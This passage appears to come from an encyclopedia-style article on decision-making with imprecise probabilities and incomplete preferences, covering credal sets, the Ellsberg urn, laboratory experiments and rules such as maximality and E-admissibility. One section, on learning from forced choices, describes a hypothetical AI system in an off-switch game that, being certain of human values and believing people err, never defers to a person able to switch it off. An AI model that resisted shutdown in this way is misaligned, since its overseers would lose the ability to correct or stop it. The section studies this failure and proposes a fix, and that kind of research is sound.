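# Decision rules under imprecise probabilities and incomplete comparisons of risk

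## Sets of probabilities and incomplete preferences

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory and decision theory that uses a set of probability distributions, rather than a single one, to represent what someone believes or what a body of evidence supports. It is meant for cases where the data are too sparse or conflicting to determine a single distribution. For example, a regulator licensing a new kind of vehicle may have good reason to think that its fatal crash rate lies between two figures, but no good reason to pick any particular figure in between. Using a set makes some decisions harder, because one option can look better than another under some of the distributions and worse under the rest.

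The starting point is expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. An option yields some outcome in each possible state of the world, and a utility number measures how good that outcome is. If p(ω) is the probability of state ω, and f(ω) is the utility that option f yields in that state, then the expected utility of f is

Eₚ(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω),

where the sum runs over all the states. A person who follows the theory chooses the option with the largest sum. Any two sums are either equal or unequal, so the theory ranks every pair of options.

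Statistics or symmetry give us the probabilities for dice and coins, but not for most other things. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where numerical probabilities exist, from "uncertainty", where they do not. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the most influential reply in 1954, showing that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution, whether or not statistics support that distribution. If the axioms are requirements of rationality, Knight's distinction makes no difference to what a rational person does.

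### The Ellsberg urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a choice in which many people break these axioms and, after thinking it over, want to go on breaking them. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. (Ellsberg's were black and yellow; later writers often use blue.) Someone draws one ball at random. There are four bets:

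| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very commonly choose bet I over bet II and bet IV over bet III. Bet I wins with probability 1/3 and bet IV with probability 2/3, while the chances of winning bets II and III depend on the hidden mix.

No single distribution produces this pair of preferences. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. Preferring I to II requires r > b. Preferring IV to III requires b + y > r + y, which reduces to b > r. The argument does not depend on the size of the prize, so changing the utilities does not help. The preferences violate Savage's sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share must not affect the choice between them. Bets I and II pay the same on yellow, as do III and IV, and the two choices are otherwise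 identical.

Ignoring probability altogether does not provide the answer either. All four bets have the same best and worst payoffs, so a person who looked only at those would be indifferent among them. Ellsberg concluded that the information about the urn amounts to neither risk nor complete ignorance, and that people were responding to its "ambiguity", a quality that depends on "the amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information". The usual definition today is a little narrower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), a prospect is risky if its outcomes have known probabilities, and ambiguous if those probabilities are unknown or only partly known.

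The share of people who choose this way is less settled than the example's fame suggests. Ellsberg's own evidence was informal, though Savage was among those who stuck to choices that violated Savage's own axioms. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a 2015 review by Oechssler and Roomets in which slightly more than half of the subjects, across 40 experiments, avoided the ambiguous bets. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, which asked people how strongly they disbelieved each outcome, only 6.4% did so, though the simpler set-up may account for some of the difference. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested the full set of Savage's axioms and found that people's choices fit expected utility as well under uncertainty as under risk, with large differences between individuals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a deflationary reading, in which people avoid the ambiguous bets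 because they suspect that whoever offers them has rigged them. These findings matter more for psychology than for how to describe the evidence about the urn, which is the same whatever people choose.

### Credal sets

The evidence fixes the probability of red at 1/3. The probability of blue, call it λ, may be anything from 0 to 2/3, and yellow has the remainder. The distributions over red, blue and yellow that remain open are therefore

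P = {(1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) : 0 ≤ λ ≤ 2/3}.

There are only 61 possible urns, but a person unsure which of them is on the table could reasonably hold any weighted average of their distributions, and these averages include every distribution in between. A set like P, which contains the probability distributions that the evidence leaves open, is called a *credal set*, a term due to the philosopher Isaac Levi. It is often pictured as a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

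Under a credal set an option has a range of expected utilities, and the two ends of the range have names:

lower expectation of f = the minimum of Eₚ(f) over all p in P
upper expectation of f = the maximum of Eₚ(f) over all p in P

Let $100 be worth 6 units of utility and $0 worth none, as in Ellsberg's own illustration. Then

E(I) = 6 × 1/3 = 2 under every distribution in P
E(II) = 6 × λ, which runs from 0 (at λ = 0) to 4 (at λ = 2/3)

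Bet I has a lower and an upper expectation of 2. Bet II has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 4. Bet III has an expectation of 6 × (1 − λ), which ranges from 2 to 6, and bet IV has an expectation of exactly 4. For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the lower and upper expectations are the event's lower and upper probabilities, which for blue are 0 and 2/3.

These ranges are convenient summaries, but they lose information. Blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3. Adding the endpoints would put the probability of "blue or yellow" between 0 and 4/3, but it is exactly 2/3 under every distribution in P, because any increase in the probability of blue lowers that of yellow by the same amount. The two intervals leave out this constraint, so it is safer to calculate under each distribution separately and then take the range of the results.

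Credal sets can represent quite different situations, the simplest of which is incomplete evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and a second, which may be biased to any degree, has never been tossed. A single distribution would normally give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins. With credal sets, the probability of heads is at or near 1/2 for the first coin and takes every value from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single distributions answer that the coins still differ in how far the next toss would move the estimate. That is correct, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this difference gives no reason to prefer a bet on the first coin, and many people do prefer it.

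Evidence can also establish the probability of each event without establishing how the events depend on each other. If each of two safety valves works with probability 0.9, and nothing is known about whether they tend to fail together, the probability that both work lies anywhere between 0.8 and 0.9. The familiar answer of 0.81 assumes independence, which the evidence may not support.

Conflicting evidence can make a credal set wide even when there is plenty of evidence. For example, two equally reliable witnesses may report opposite biases in the same coin. The width of a probability interval is therefore not a good measure of how much evidence supports it.

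A set of probabilities can also represent disagreement among experts. Averaging their opinions into a single distribution can lose a point on which they all agree. Suppose two experts regard two events as independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The averaged distribution gives each event a probability of 1/2, but it gives a probability of 5/18 that both occur, rather than the 1/4 that independence requires. A set containing only the two original distributions preserves the agreement on independence. Much of the theory, however, uses convex sets, which include every average of their members and so would lose this agreement.

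### Incomplete preference

Savage's completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An *incomplete preference* is an ordering that violates this axiom because, for some pairs, the person neither prefers one option to the other nor regards them as equally good. Liu quotes a passage in which Savage considers leaving some pairs unranked to capture feelings of indecision "which we may be reluctant to identify with indifference".

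Neither state involves a preference, so the usual way to tell them apart is to improve one of the options slightly. Chang (2002) sets out the argument in *The Possibility of Parity*, and it goes back to Ronald de Sousa and Joseph Raz. Suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, that A+ is slightly better than A, and that A+ is still not better than B. Then A and B are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. Chang's example is a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy, described so that neither seems better. If they were equally good, another $1,000 of salary would make law the better career, but most people don't think it would.

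A sceptic can reply that one career really is better and the person merely does not know which. Chang thinks this reply has some force for careers but much less for a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, where the only question is which tastes better to the drinker, who can hardly fail to know. She argues that such pairs may still be comparable, by a fourth relation she calls parity. Philosophers who accept this reserve "incomparable" for pairs that stand in no positive relation of value at all. The definition of incomplete preference is compatible with either view, since it requires only that neither option is preferred and that the two are not equally good.

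Economists have had a different worry, that incomplete preferences can never show in behaviour. A person who must choose will choose something, and then either will or will not accept a small bribe to switch. If choosing is all there is to preferring, there is no third category besides preference and indifference. A single choice is weak evidence, however, and several choices together can be inconsistent with a complete ranking. No stable, complete ranking would lead someone who holds A to refuse a slightly improved B and, had they held B instead, to refuse a slightly improved A. There is some laboratory evidence too. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, devised a mechanism that identifies the choices that broad classes of complete preferences could generate. Many of the choices that did not fit expected utility did not fit even the flexible models of complete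 preferences, which they interpret as a sign that people could not rank the options.

### Unanimity

The economist Truman Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper that first circulated in 1986, connected incomplete preferences with sets of probabilities. Its rule is that a person prefers A to B if and only if

Eₚ(A) > Eₚ(B) for every p in P.

Bewley derived the rule from a standard set of axioms for expected utility. He dropped completeness and kept the others, including transitivity and the principle that more utility is better. He then proved that preferences satisfying the remaining axioms have exactly this form for some closed convex set of distributions. If the set has only one member, the result is ordinary expected utility. The "fatness" of the set measures the amount of Knightian uncertainty. Bewley acknowledged that most of the mathematics was already in the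 work of Robert Aumann, Cedric Smith and Peter Walley. He regarded as new his emphasis on the added assumption that people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative. Hill (2016) calls Bewley's result the benchmark model of its type.

Part of Bewley's motivation was the observation that two colleagues with the same aims and information often disagree about what to do. Under the standard theory, that normally means they hold different probabilities and so should be glad to bet against each other, but people rarely are. Under the unanimity rule, they would bet on an event only if one's lowest probability for it exceeded the other's highest.

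Applied to the urn, the rule ranks some pairs easily. Bet IV is worth 4 and bet I is worth 2 under every distribution, so IV is better. Overlapping ranges need not prevent a ranking either. Compare bet III, worth between 2 and 6, with a new bet that pays 7 units on yellow alone, worth between 0 and about 4.7. Under any given λ the difference is

6(1 − λ) − 7(2/3 − λ) = 4/3 + λ,

which is always positive. Bet III therefore wins under every distribution, even though it pays less if the ball is yellow.

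The rule does not rank bet I, on red, against bet II, on blue. Bet I is worth 2 and bet II is worth 6λ, so bet I is better when λ is below 1/3 and worse when λ is above it. The small-improvement test confirms that this is not a tie. If the value of bet I rises from 2 to 2.1, bet II is still better for high values of λ. The prize on red would have to more than double, from 6 units to over 12, for bet I to be better under every distribution. In contrast, bet I is exactly equal in value to a bet that a fair die will show a one or a two, and any increase in the value of either bet breaks that tie.

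Bets III and IV are unranked for the same reason. The unanimity rule therefore does not account for the choices that made Ellsberg's urn famous, and Bewley notes that they neither confirm nor contradict his theory. To get from the credal set to "I and IV", a person needs a further principle, such as giving extra weight to the lower expectation, which is close to what Ellsberg proposed. Others would give more weight to the upper expectation and choose II and III. Two people could agree on the evidence, the credal set and the value of every outcome, and still choose differently without either going against a preference. Bewley accepted this indeterminacy and suspected that it was a real feature of economic life. It is less comfortable for someone who needs to know what to do when the distributions disagree and has to defend the decision afterwards.

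## Where incomplete comparisons of risk come from

In Ellsberg's urn, the bets on red and on blue are unranked because the evidence does not determine the share of blue balls. Two risks can also be unranked even when every probability is known, if the person comparing them has not decided how bad one outcome is relative to another.

Suppose a safety evaluator has to compare two systems. System A kills one person with probability 10%, and system B kills 100 people with probability 0.05%. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B, so B looks safer. The evaluator may think, however, that a disaster with 100 victims is worse than 100 separate deaths, perhaps because it can destroy a whole community. If 100 deaths count as 1,000 times one death, the expected losses are

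A: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1
B: 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5

and A looks safer. The two losses are equal when 100 deaths count as 200 times one death. An evaluator who finds both 100 and 1,000 reasonable as weights therefore has no ranking.

This is not a tie, because a small improvement to A would not settle the comparison. A's probability would have to fall from 10% to below 5% before A had the smaller loss under both weights. To settle it, the evaluator needs a more exact view of how much worse 100 deaths are than one. More testing would not help, because the evaluator already knows the probabilities.

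### Many utility functions

Each weight in the example amounts to a different utility function. The economist Robert Aumann began the formal study of such preferences in 1962, by asking what remains of expected utility theory without the completeness axiom. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the full answer for options whose probabilities are known. A person whose preferences satisfy the other standard axioms regards A as at least as good as B if and only if

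E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in U,

where U is a set of utility functions. The axioms that remain are transitivity, continuity and independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. The committee picture works here too, except that the members now accept the same probabilities and disagree about the value of the outcomes.

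The preferences do not determine U uniquely. Adding an average of two functions already in the set changes no ranking, because an option that scores higher than another on both functions also scores higher on their average. The evaluator above could accept every weight between 100 and 1,000 and still rank exactly the same pairs.

Bewley's theorem, which has many probability distributions and one utility function, also drops completeness, but it still assumes that a person can rank any two lotteries once the state of the world is known. That assumption forces the utility function to be unique, so all the incompleteness comes from the credal set. Someone who fits Bewley's theory would have a single weight for 100 deaths and would always be able to rank A and B. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the two cases indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness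 in tastes.

The source of the incompleteness can affect whether more information helps someone choose. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of a person who cannot choose between two insurance policies. Information about their health may help them decide if they don't know how likely they are to fall ill, but it won't help if they are unsure how much risk they are willing to bear.

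### Both at once

Many real evaluators will be unsure of both. In the simplest model that allows this, A is at least as good as B if and only if

Eₚ[u(A)] ≥ Eₚ[u(B)] for every p in P and every u in U.

Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni supplied axioms for models of this kind in 2013, starting from strict preference. Riella (2015) derived the same models from weak preference ("at least as good as") in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*. The formula pairs every distribution with every utility function. In 1995, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane had worked with a more general set of pairs of one distribution and one utility function, in which some combinations may be missing.

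Including the missing combinations can remove a ranking that every reviewer accepts. Suppose that two reviewers compare system A with a variant of B whose probability of killing 100 people is uncertain. One reviewer puts the probability at 0.02% and counts 100 deaths as 1,000 times as bad as one death. The other puts it at 0.2% and counts them as 100 times as bad. Each arrives at an expected loss of 0.2, which is worse than A's 0.1, so they agree that A is safer. But if all combinations are allowed, the low probability can be paired with the low weight, although neither reviewer holds both views. The variant's loss is then only 0.02, so A is no longer safer under every combination. The simple formula suits an evaluator who is unsure about the probability and the weight separately, but it can miss an agreement among panel members who have definite opinions.

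### Stochastic dominance

Even when an evaluator is unwilling to name any weights, some comparisons have the same result under every utility function in a very large set. Statisticians and economists have long used two such sets.

Under first-order stochastic dominance, one risk dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that respects the order of the outcomes, and higher under at least one. An equivalent test doesn't use utilities. For every level of harm, the dominating risk must have no greater chance of reaching that level or worse, and for at least one level it must have a smaller chance. System A has a 10% chance of causing at least one death, against 0.05% for B, but only B has any chance of causing 100 deaths, so neither dominates the other.

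Second-order stochastic dominance ranks more pairs because it uses a smaller set of utility functions. For deaths, it keeps only those in which each further death is at least as bad as the one before, so 100 deaths are at least 100 times as bad as one. With money, the same condition describes people who dislike risk. Second-order dominance still does not rank A and B, because B is better at a weight of 100 and A is better at 1,000. Now take a system C that kills 100 people with probability 0.1%. Its expected number of deaths is 0.1, the same as A's, and first-order dominance does not rank the two. With a weight of k, C's expected loss is 0.001 × k, which is at least 0.1 whenever k is at least 100. So A dominates C to the second order, and an evaluator can conclude that A is at least as safe without choosing a value for k.

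Both kinds of dominance, in their usual form, assume known probabilities. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, drop that assumption and also allow for any amount of information about utilities, from a bare order of outcomes to a full numerical scale. They represent what is known about a person's values with two orderings, either of which may be incomplete. The first ranks outcomes, such as no deaths above one death. The second ranks improvements, such as avoiding the hundredth death at least as high as avoiding the first. U is the set of all utility functions that agree with both orderings. With no comparisons of improvements, this gives first-order dominance. Adding the judgement that avoiding each death matters at least as much as avoiding the one before it gives second-order dominance, and further comparisons shrink U towards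 a single scale.

The strictest of their rules for comparing two options requires the comparison to hold across all of U and the whole credal set. Suppose that A's probability of killing one person lies between 5% and 10%, C's probability of killing 100 lies between 0.1% and 0.2%, and any combination is possible. A is still at least as safe as C under every distribution and every weight of 100 or more. If C's probability might be as low as 0.05%, the rule no longer ranks A and C, since C could then be as safe as B.

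The approach suits outcomes that combine a measured quantity, such as repair costs, with one that is only graded, such as the severity of an injury. Jansen and colleagues also point out that an ordering can be incomplete because data are missing, even if everyone's preferences are complete. For example, a company that knows its customers only from a few purchases and a survey may be unable to work out their full rankings, even if every customer could rank everything.

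### Experiments

Aumann thought completeness was wrong as a description of real life and also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, quote this passage and test the descriptive claim. Their participants made 21 choices between two urns of red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the colour they had picked. The first urn's contents were known and ranged across the choices from all red to all black in steps of five balls. The second held the same unknown mix of 100 balls throughout. Participants could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

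Someone who has a single probability for the second urn, or who judges it by a fixed mixture of its worst and best cases, should tick that box at most once, at the point where the two urns are equally good. About half of the participants ticked it repeatedly. Hardly anyone did so when choosing between an urn with known contents and a guaranteed sum of money, so carelessness and an inability to notice small differences are unlikely explanations.

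A taste for randomising could still explain this pattern, since tossing a coin between a known and an unknown urn is a form of hedging. To separate this taste from incomplete preferences, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment that measured what people would pay for the random device. They assumed that someone with complete preferences who kept choosing the device would pay something for it. Of the participants who had shown the pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Roughly a quarter of all participants were therefore clear cases of incompleteness.

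Nielsen and Rigotti asked people more directly, recruiting 639 participants online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's "word of the day", three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them equally, or say they did not know how they ranked them. To encourage careful answers, the experimenters used the rankings to predict which of two other gambles each person would prefer, and paid out based on the prediction. They left "don't know" answers out of the data used for this.

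In this experiment, 39% of participants answered "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seem to have distinguished "don't know" from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% of participants ranked them the same and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". They also tended to report indifference when the gambles had similar payoffs and to answer "don't know" when the payoffs were far apart.

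Unknown probabilities had surprisingly little to do with whether participants left pairs unranked. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported at least one unranked pair, against 36% of those who were sure. The share was almost unchanged, at 37%, among about 300 other participants who faced the same gambles but were told the probability was one third or one half. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from tastes, here attitudes to risk, rather than beliefs. This conclusion may not apply to harder problems. In another treatment, with 200 people, they hid some of the payoffs or expressed them as arithmetic, and about half the answers to the most convoluted questions were "don't know".

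Halevy and colleagues point out a weakness in the design. The prediction method cannot detect a preference for randomising over having either gamble, so a person with that preference might also answer "don't know". The mechanism in their own study avoids this problem. The study's 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger. More money is always better, so tastes play no part and any incompleteness must come from beliefs. Subjects could mix the two bets. For each bet, they also stated which known chance of winning they considered equivalent, and they could give a range.

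Subjects chose to mix in 63% of rounds. In 32% of those rounds, their answers fitted indifference, with both bets valued at exactly a one-half chance. Another 38% fitted complete preferences with a liking for hedging. The other 30% fitted neither, and Halevy and colleagues attribute these to incompleteness. They regard this share as a lower bound because people with incomplete preferences may happen to answer like people with complete ones.

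Subjects showed more indecision and less indifference when they compared two nearly equal rectangles, which required trading height against width, than when they compared two nearly equal squares. The problems were about equally hard, since people were about as good at picking the larger square (58%) as the larger rectangle (55%). But subjects gave a range in 54% of cases for the rectangles, compared with 32% for the squares. Half the subjects valued both bets at exactly one half for the squares, and only 18% did for the rectangles.

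Other researchers let people put off choosing. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) identified people who sometimes deferred but otherwise chose consistently. For most of them, a model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained their behavior better than a model with complete preferences. Deferral is weaker evidence than the mixing experiments, because people may also wait to learn more or keep their options open.

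All the representation theorems above give up completeness but keep transitivity, which people's actual choices may not satisfy. Dembo and colleagues found departures from both completeness and transitivity in the same choices. They note that such preferences are coherent in principle, but that nobody has yet built them into a model with the independence axiom on which the standard theories rely. Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that without completeness it also becomes computationally hard to check whether a set of observed choices fits the theory, and that the check may require infinitely many observations.

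### Learning from forced choices

Most of these experiments gave people some way to avoid choosing, but developers of AI systems usually do not. To train a language model, they commonly show a person two of its answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to estimate what people value. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) work out what an AI system will infer when a person who cannot rank two options has to pick one.

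They model a person with two utility functions. When forced to choose, the person combines the two, with a weight w on the first and 1 − w on the second, and w varies a little from one choice to the next. The evaluator of systems A and B might blend the weights of 100 and 1,000 into a figure that averages 190, with a standard deviation of about 27. The evaluator will choose A when the figure exceeds 200, which will happen in about a third of cases, and B otherwise.

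In general, let d₁ and d₂ be the advantage of option x over option y under the two utility functions, t the average value of w, and τ its standard deviation. The probability of choosing x is then approximately

Φ( [t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂] / (τ |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This has the same form as a standard model of a person who has one utility function and makes random mistakes. To an AI system that assumes a single utility function, someone whose two sets of values are perfectly stable therefore looks like someone who errs. There is one clue to the difference. In the standard model the noise is the same for every pair of options, but here it is largest where the two utility functions disagree most.

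The mistake could affect whether the system accepts human control. Benavoli and colleagues consider a game, first studied by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, in which an AI system can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. If the system is certain of what the person wants and believes that the person makes mistakes, deferring can only make things worse, so the system will never do it. Forcing people to choose between options they can't compare can lead the system to believe that they make mistakes even when they don't. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable, and having the system learn several utility functions. They prove that, if the person is rational, no other action then beats deferring.

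The argument works only if the weight varies. A person who always combined the two functions in the same way would look like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, and the system would learn a ranking that the person does not hold. The system must also be certain about what the person wants. If it remains uncertain, it may still do best to defer, even to someone who appears to make mistakes.

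There is some evidence for the first step. Nielsen and Rigotti also offered participants the same gambles without the options of indifference and "don't know", and intransitive choices became far more common. Pairs that a participant had elsewhere called equal or unranked accounted for about a third of these choices. But participants also reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when those options were available. Some of these reversals may reflect incompleteness that participants were unaware of, and some are probably ordinary error, which an extra answer option would not remove.

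## Rules that eliminate options: interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility

A person who cannot rank every pair of options can often still rule some out. Interval dominance, maximality and E-admissibility all do this with a credal set, but each uses a different criterion for eliminating an option. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares them on a small example in which each rule leaves a different set of options.

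Someone is about to toss a coin. The probability of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70, and the person choosing knows nothing more about it. There are six options, with payoffs in units of utility:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4p | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 − 4p | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 + p | 2.28 | 2.70 |
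| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 − 2.5p | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 4.4p − 0.3 | 0.932 | 2.78 |

Expected utility is linear in p, so each option's lower and upper expectations are at the ends of the interval. No option has a payoff at least as high as another's on both heads and tails, so the payoffs alone do not eliminate any option.

### Interval dominance

Interval dominance compares the ranges in the last two columns. It drops an option f if, for some rival g,

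lower expectation of g > upper expectation of f.

We need to compare each option only with the one that has the highest lower expectation, which here is option 5 at 2.35. Option 4 has an upper expectation of 2.30, so the rule eliminates it. The others all have upper expectations of at least 2.35, so the rule keeps options 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

The reasoning is easy to defend, since option 4 at its best is worse than option 5 at its worst. The rule also needs only two numbers per option, which helps if separate teams have assessed the options and reported only ranges. Bradley (2015), in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, also considers a much stricter version, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg discussed. It keeps an option only if its lower expectation is at least as high as every rival's upper expectation. This version often eliminates every option, as it does here.

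The weakness of interval dominance shows in options 1 and 6. Their ranges almost coincide, so the rule cannot separate them. But under any given p, the difference between them is

4p − (4.4p − 0.3) = 0.3 − 0.4p,

which falls from 0.188 at p = 0.28 to 0.02 at p = 0.70. Option 1 is therefore better under every distribution in the set. Interval dominance misses this because it sets option 1's value at p = 0.28, which is 1.12, against option 6's value at p = 0.70, which is 2.78. The coin cannot have both probabilities at once.

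### Maximality

Maximality avoids this mistake by applying Bewley's unanimity rule to the whole menu of options. It drops f if, for some rival g,

Eₚ(g) > Eₚ(f) for every p in P.

The name "maximality" comes from the statistician Peter Walley, who set out the rule in 1991. When the credal set includes its endpoints, as it does here, the condition is the same as requiring the lower expectation of the difference g − f to be above zero. For any two options,

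lower expectation of (g − f) ≥ lower expectation of g − upper expectation of f,

so maximality drops everything that interval dominance drops, and sometimes more. The two sides are equal if g's worst case and f's best case can occur under the same distribution. That would happen if g and f depended on two different coins and any combination of biases was possible. Interval dominance would then lose nothing in comparing the two.

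For the single coin, maximality eliminates option 6 because option 1 is better at every allowed value of p. It eliminates option 4 because option 5 is better by 2.5p − 0.65, which is always at least 0.05. Options 1, 2, 3 and 5 remain.

### E-admissibility

The third rule, which Isaac Levi proposed in 1974, starts from the distributions instead of from pairs of options. The "E" stands for expectation. The rule keeps f only if there is some p in P for which

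Eₚ(f) ≥ Eₚ(g) for every rival g.

Among the possible values of p for the coin, option 2 is best below 0.4, option 3 between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 above 2/3, so the rule keeps these three. Option 6 would be best only if p were above 0.75, which is outside the set.

E-admissibility eliminates option 5 because no value of p makes it the best. Option 5 is at least as good as option 2 only if p is at least 0.4125, and at least as good as option 3 only if p is at most 0.35, so no value of p meets both conditions. Maximality keeps option 5 because it allows a different distribution for each comparison, such as p = 0.5 against option 2 and p = 0.3 against option 3. In the committee picture, every member prefers some other option to option 5, but there is no single option that they all prefer to it.

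| Rule | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Interval dominance | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 (always worth less than option 5) |
| Maximality | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, and 6 (worse than option 1 under every p) |
| E-admissibility | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, and 5 (not the best under any p) |

The nesting in the table holds in general. Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. Γ-maximin, the worst-case rule, picks option 5 here, so its choice is maximal but need not be E-admissible. Shrinking the credal set can only eliminate further options under each of the three rules, and with a single distribution they all reduce to maximising expected utility. In the coin example, even E-admissibility leaves three options and does not rank them, so none of the three rules yields a recommendation.

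### Mixtures

A person who lets chance decide can do better than option 5. Suppose they take option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80%. The expected payoff is then

heads: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4
tails: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4

This is 0.05 more than option 5 pays, whichever way the coin lands. Troffaes takes it as a reason to doubt that option 5 should count as optimal.

The existence of such a mixture follows from a theorem that David Pearce proved in 1984 and that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane draw on in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*. Suppose there are finitely many states and options, and one option would not be the best under any probability distribution, including those outside the credal set. Then some mixture of the other options pays more than that option in every state. Option 4 is another example, since a mixture of 60% option 2 and 40%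 option 3 pays 1.2 on heads and 3.2 on tails, while option 4 pays 0.5 and 3.

Adding mixtures to the menu changes which options maximality keeps, but E-admissibility still keeps the same original options. Utkin and Augustin (2005) explain why in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information*. Under any one distribution, a mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, so it cannot exceed that of the best part. An option that was best under that distribution before the mixtures were added is therefore still best or tied for best.

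### The limits of pairwise comparison

With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. Walley proved that they also agree on larger menus if the menu includes all mixtures and the credal set is convex and closed. (A closed set includes its boundary, as the interval from 0.28 to 0.70 does.) Under these conditions, a person who is free to randomise can find the E-admissible options by comparing options in pairs. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) shows that for some other credal sets, pairwise comparisons are not enough, even when the menu includes all mixtures.

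Suppose someone is certain that a coin is not fair but has no other opinion about it, so the credal set contains every probability p of heads except 1/2. They can choose 1 unit if it lands heads, 1 unit if it lands tails, or half a unit for certain. The half unit would be among the best options only if p were 1/2, so it is not E-admissible. But neither bet beats it under every distribution in the set, and no mixture of the bets does either, since the closest one, half of each, only equals it. Maximality therefore keeps the half unit, whether or not mixtures are allowed.

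That credal set has a hole in the middle and so is not convex. The example that Schervish and colleagues construct has a convex set with part of its edge missing. There are three states, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and three options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| f₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | p₁ |
| g | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 2p₁ + p₂ |

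The credal set contains the distributions in which p₁ is at most 1/3 and p₂ is at most 2p₁, except that p₂ must be strictly less than 2p₁ when p₁ is 0.2 or lower. Option g is worth as much as f₁ only when p₂ = 2p₁. The set allows this only when p₁ is above 0.2, and then f₂ is better than both, so g is never the best option.

However, no mixture of f₁ and f₂ beats g under every distribution in the set. A mixture containing any f₂ is worth less than 0.2 when p₁ is below 0.2, and g can be worth as close to 0.2 as one likes. A mixture with no f₂ is just f₁, which ties with g under some distributions. Maximality therefore keeps g even when all mixtures are available. If we add the distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), under which all three options are worth 0.2, g becomes E-admissible, although no pairwise comparison has changed.

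For practical decisions this is a fine point, since evidence rarely settles whether a boundary value is possible, and limits of the form "at least" and "at most" always give a closed set. The requirement that the set be convex matters more. Seidenfeld and colleagues illustrate it with two medical experts who disagree about whether a patient has an allergy and also about whether the day will be sunny:

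| | Probability of allergy | Probability of sun |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Expert 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both regard the two events as independent. Treatment T₁ is worth 1 if the patient has no allergy and 0 otherwise, and T₂ is the reverse. A third plan, T₃, is to give T₁ if the day is cloudy and T₂ if it is sunny, at an extra cost of 0.01. The expected utilities are

| | T₁ | T₂ | T₃ |
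|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Expert 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

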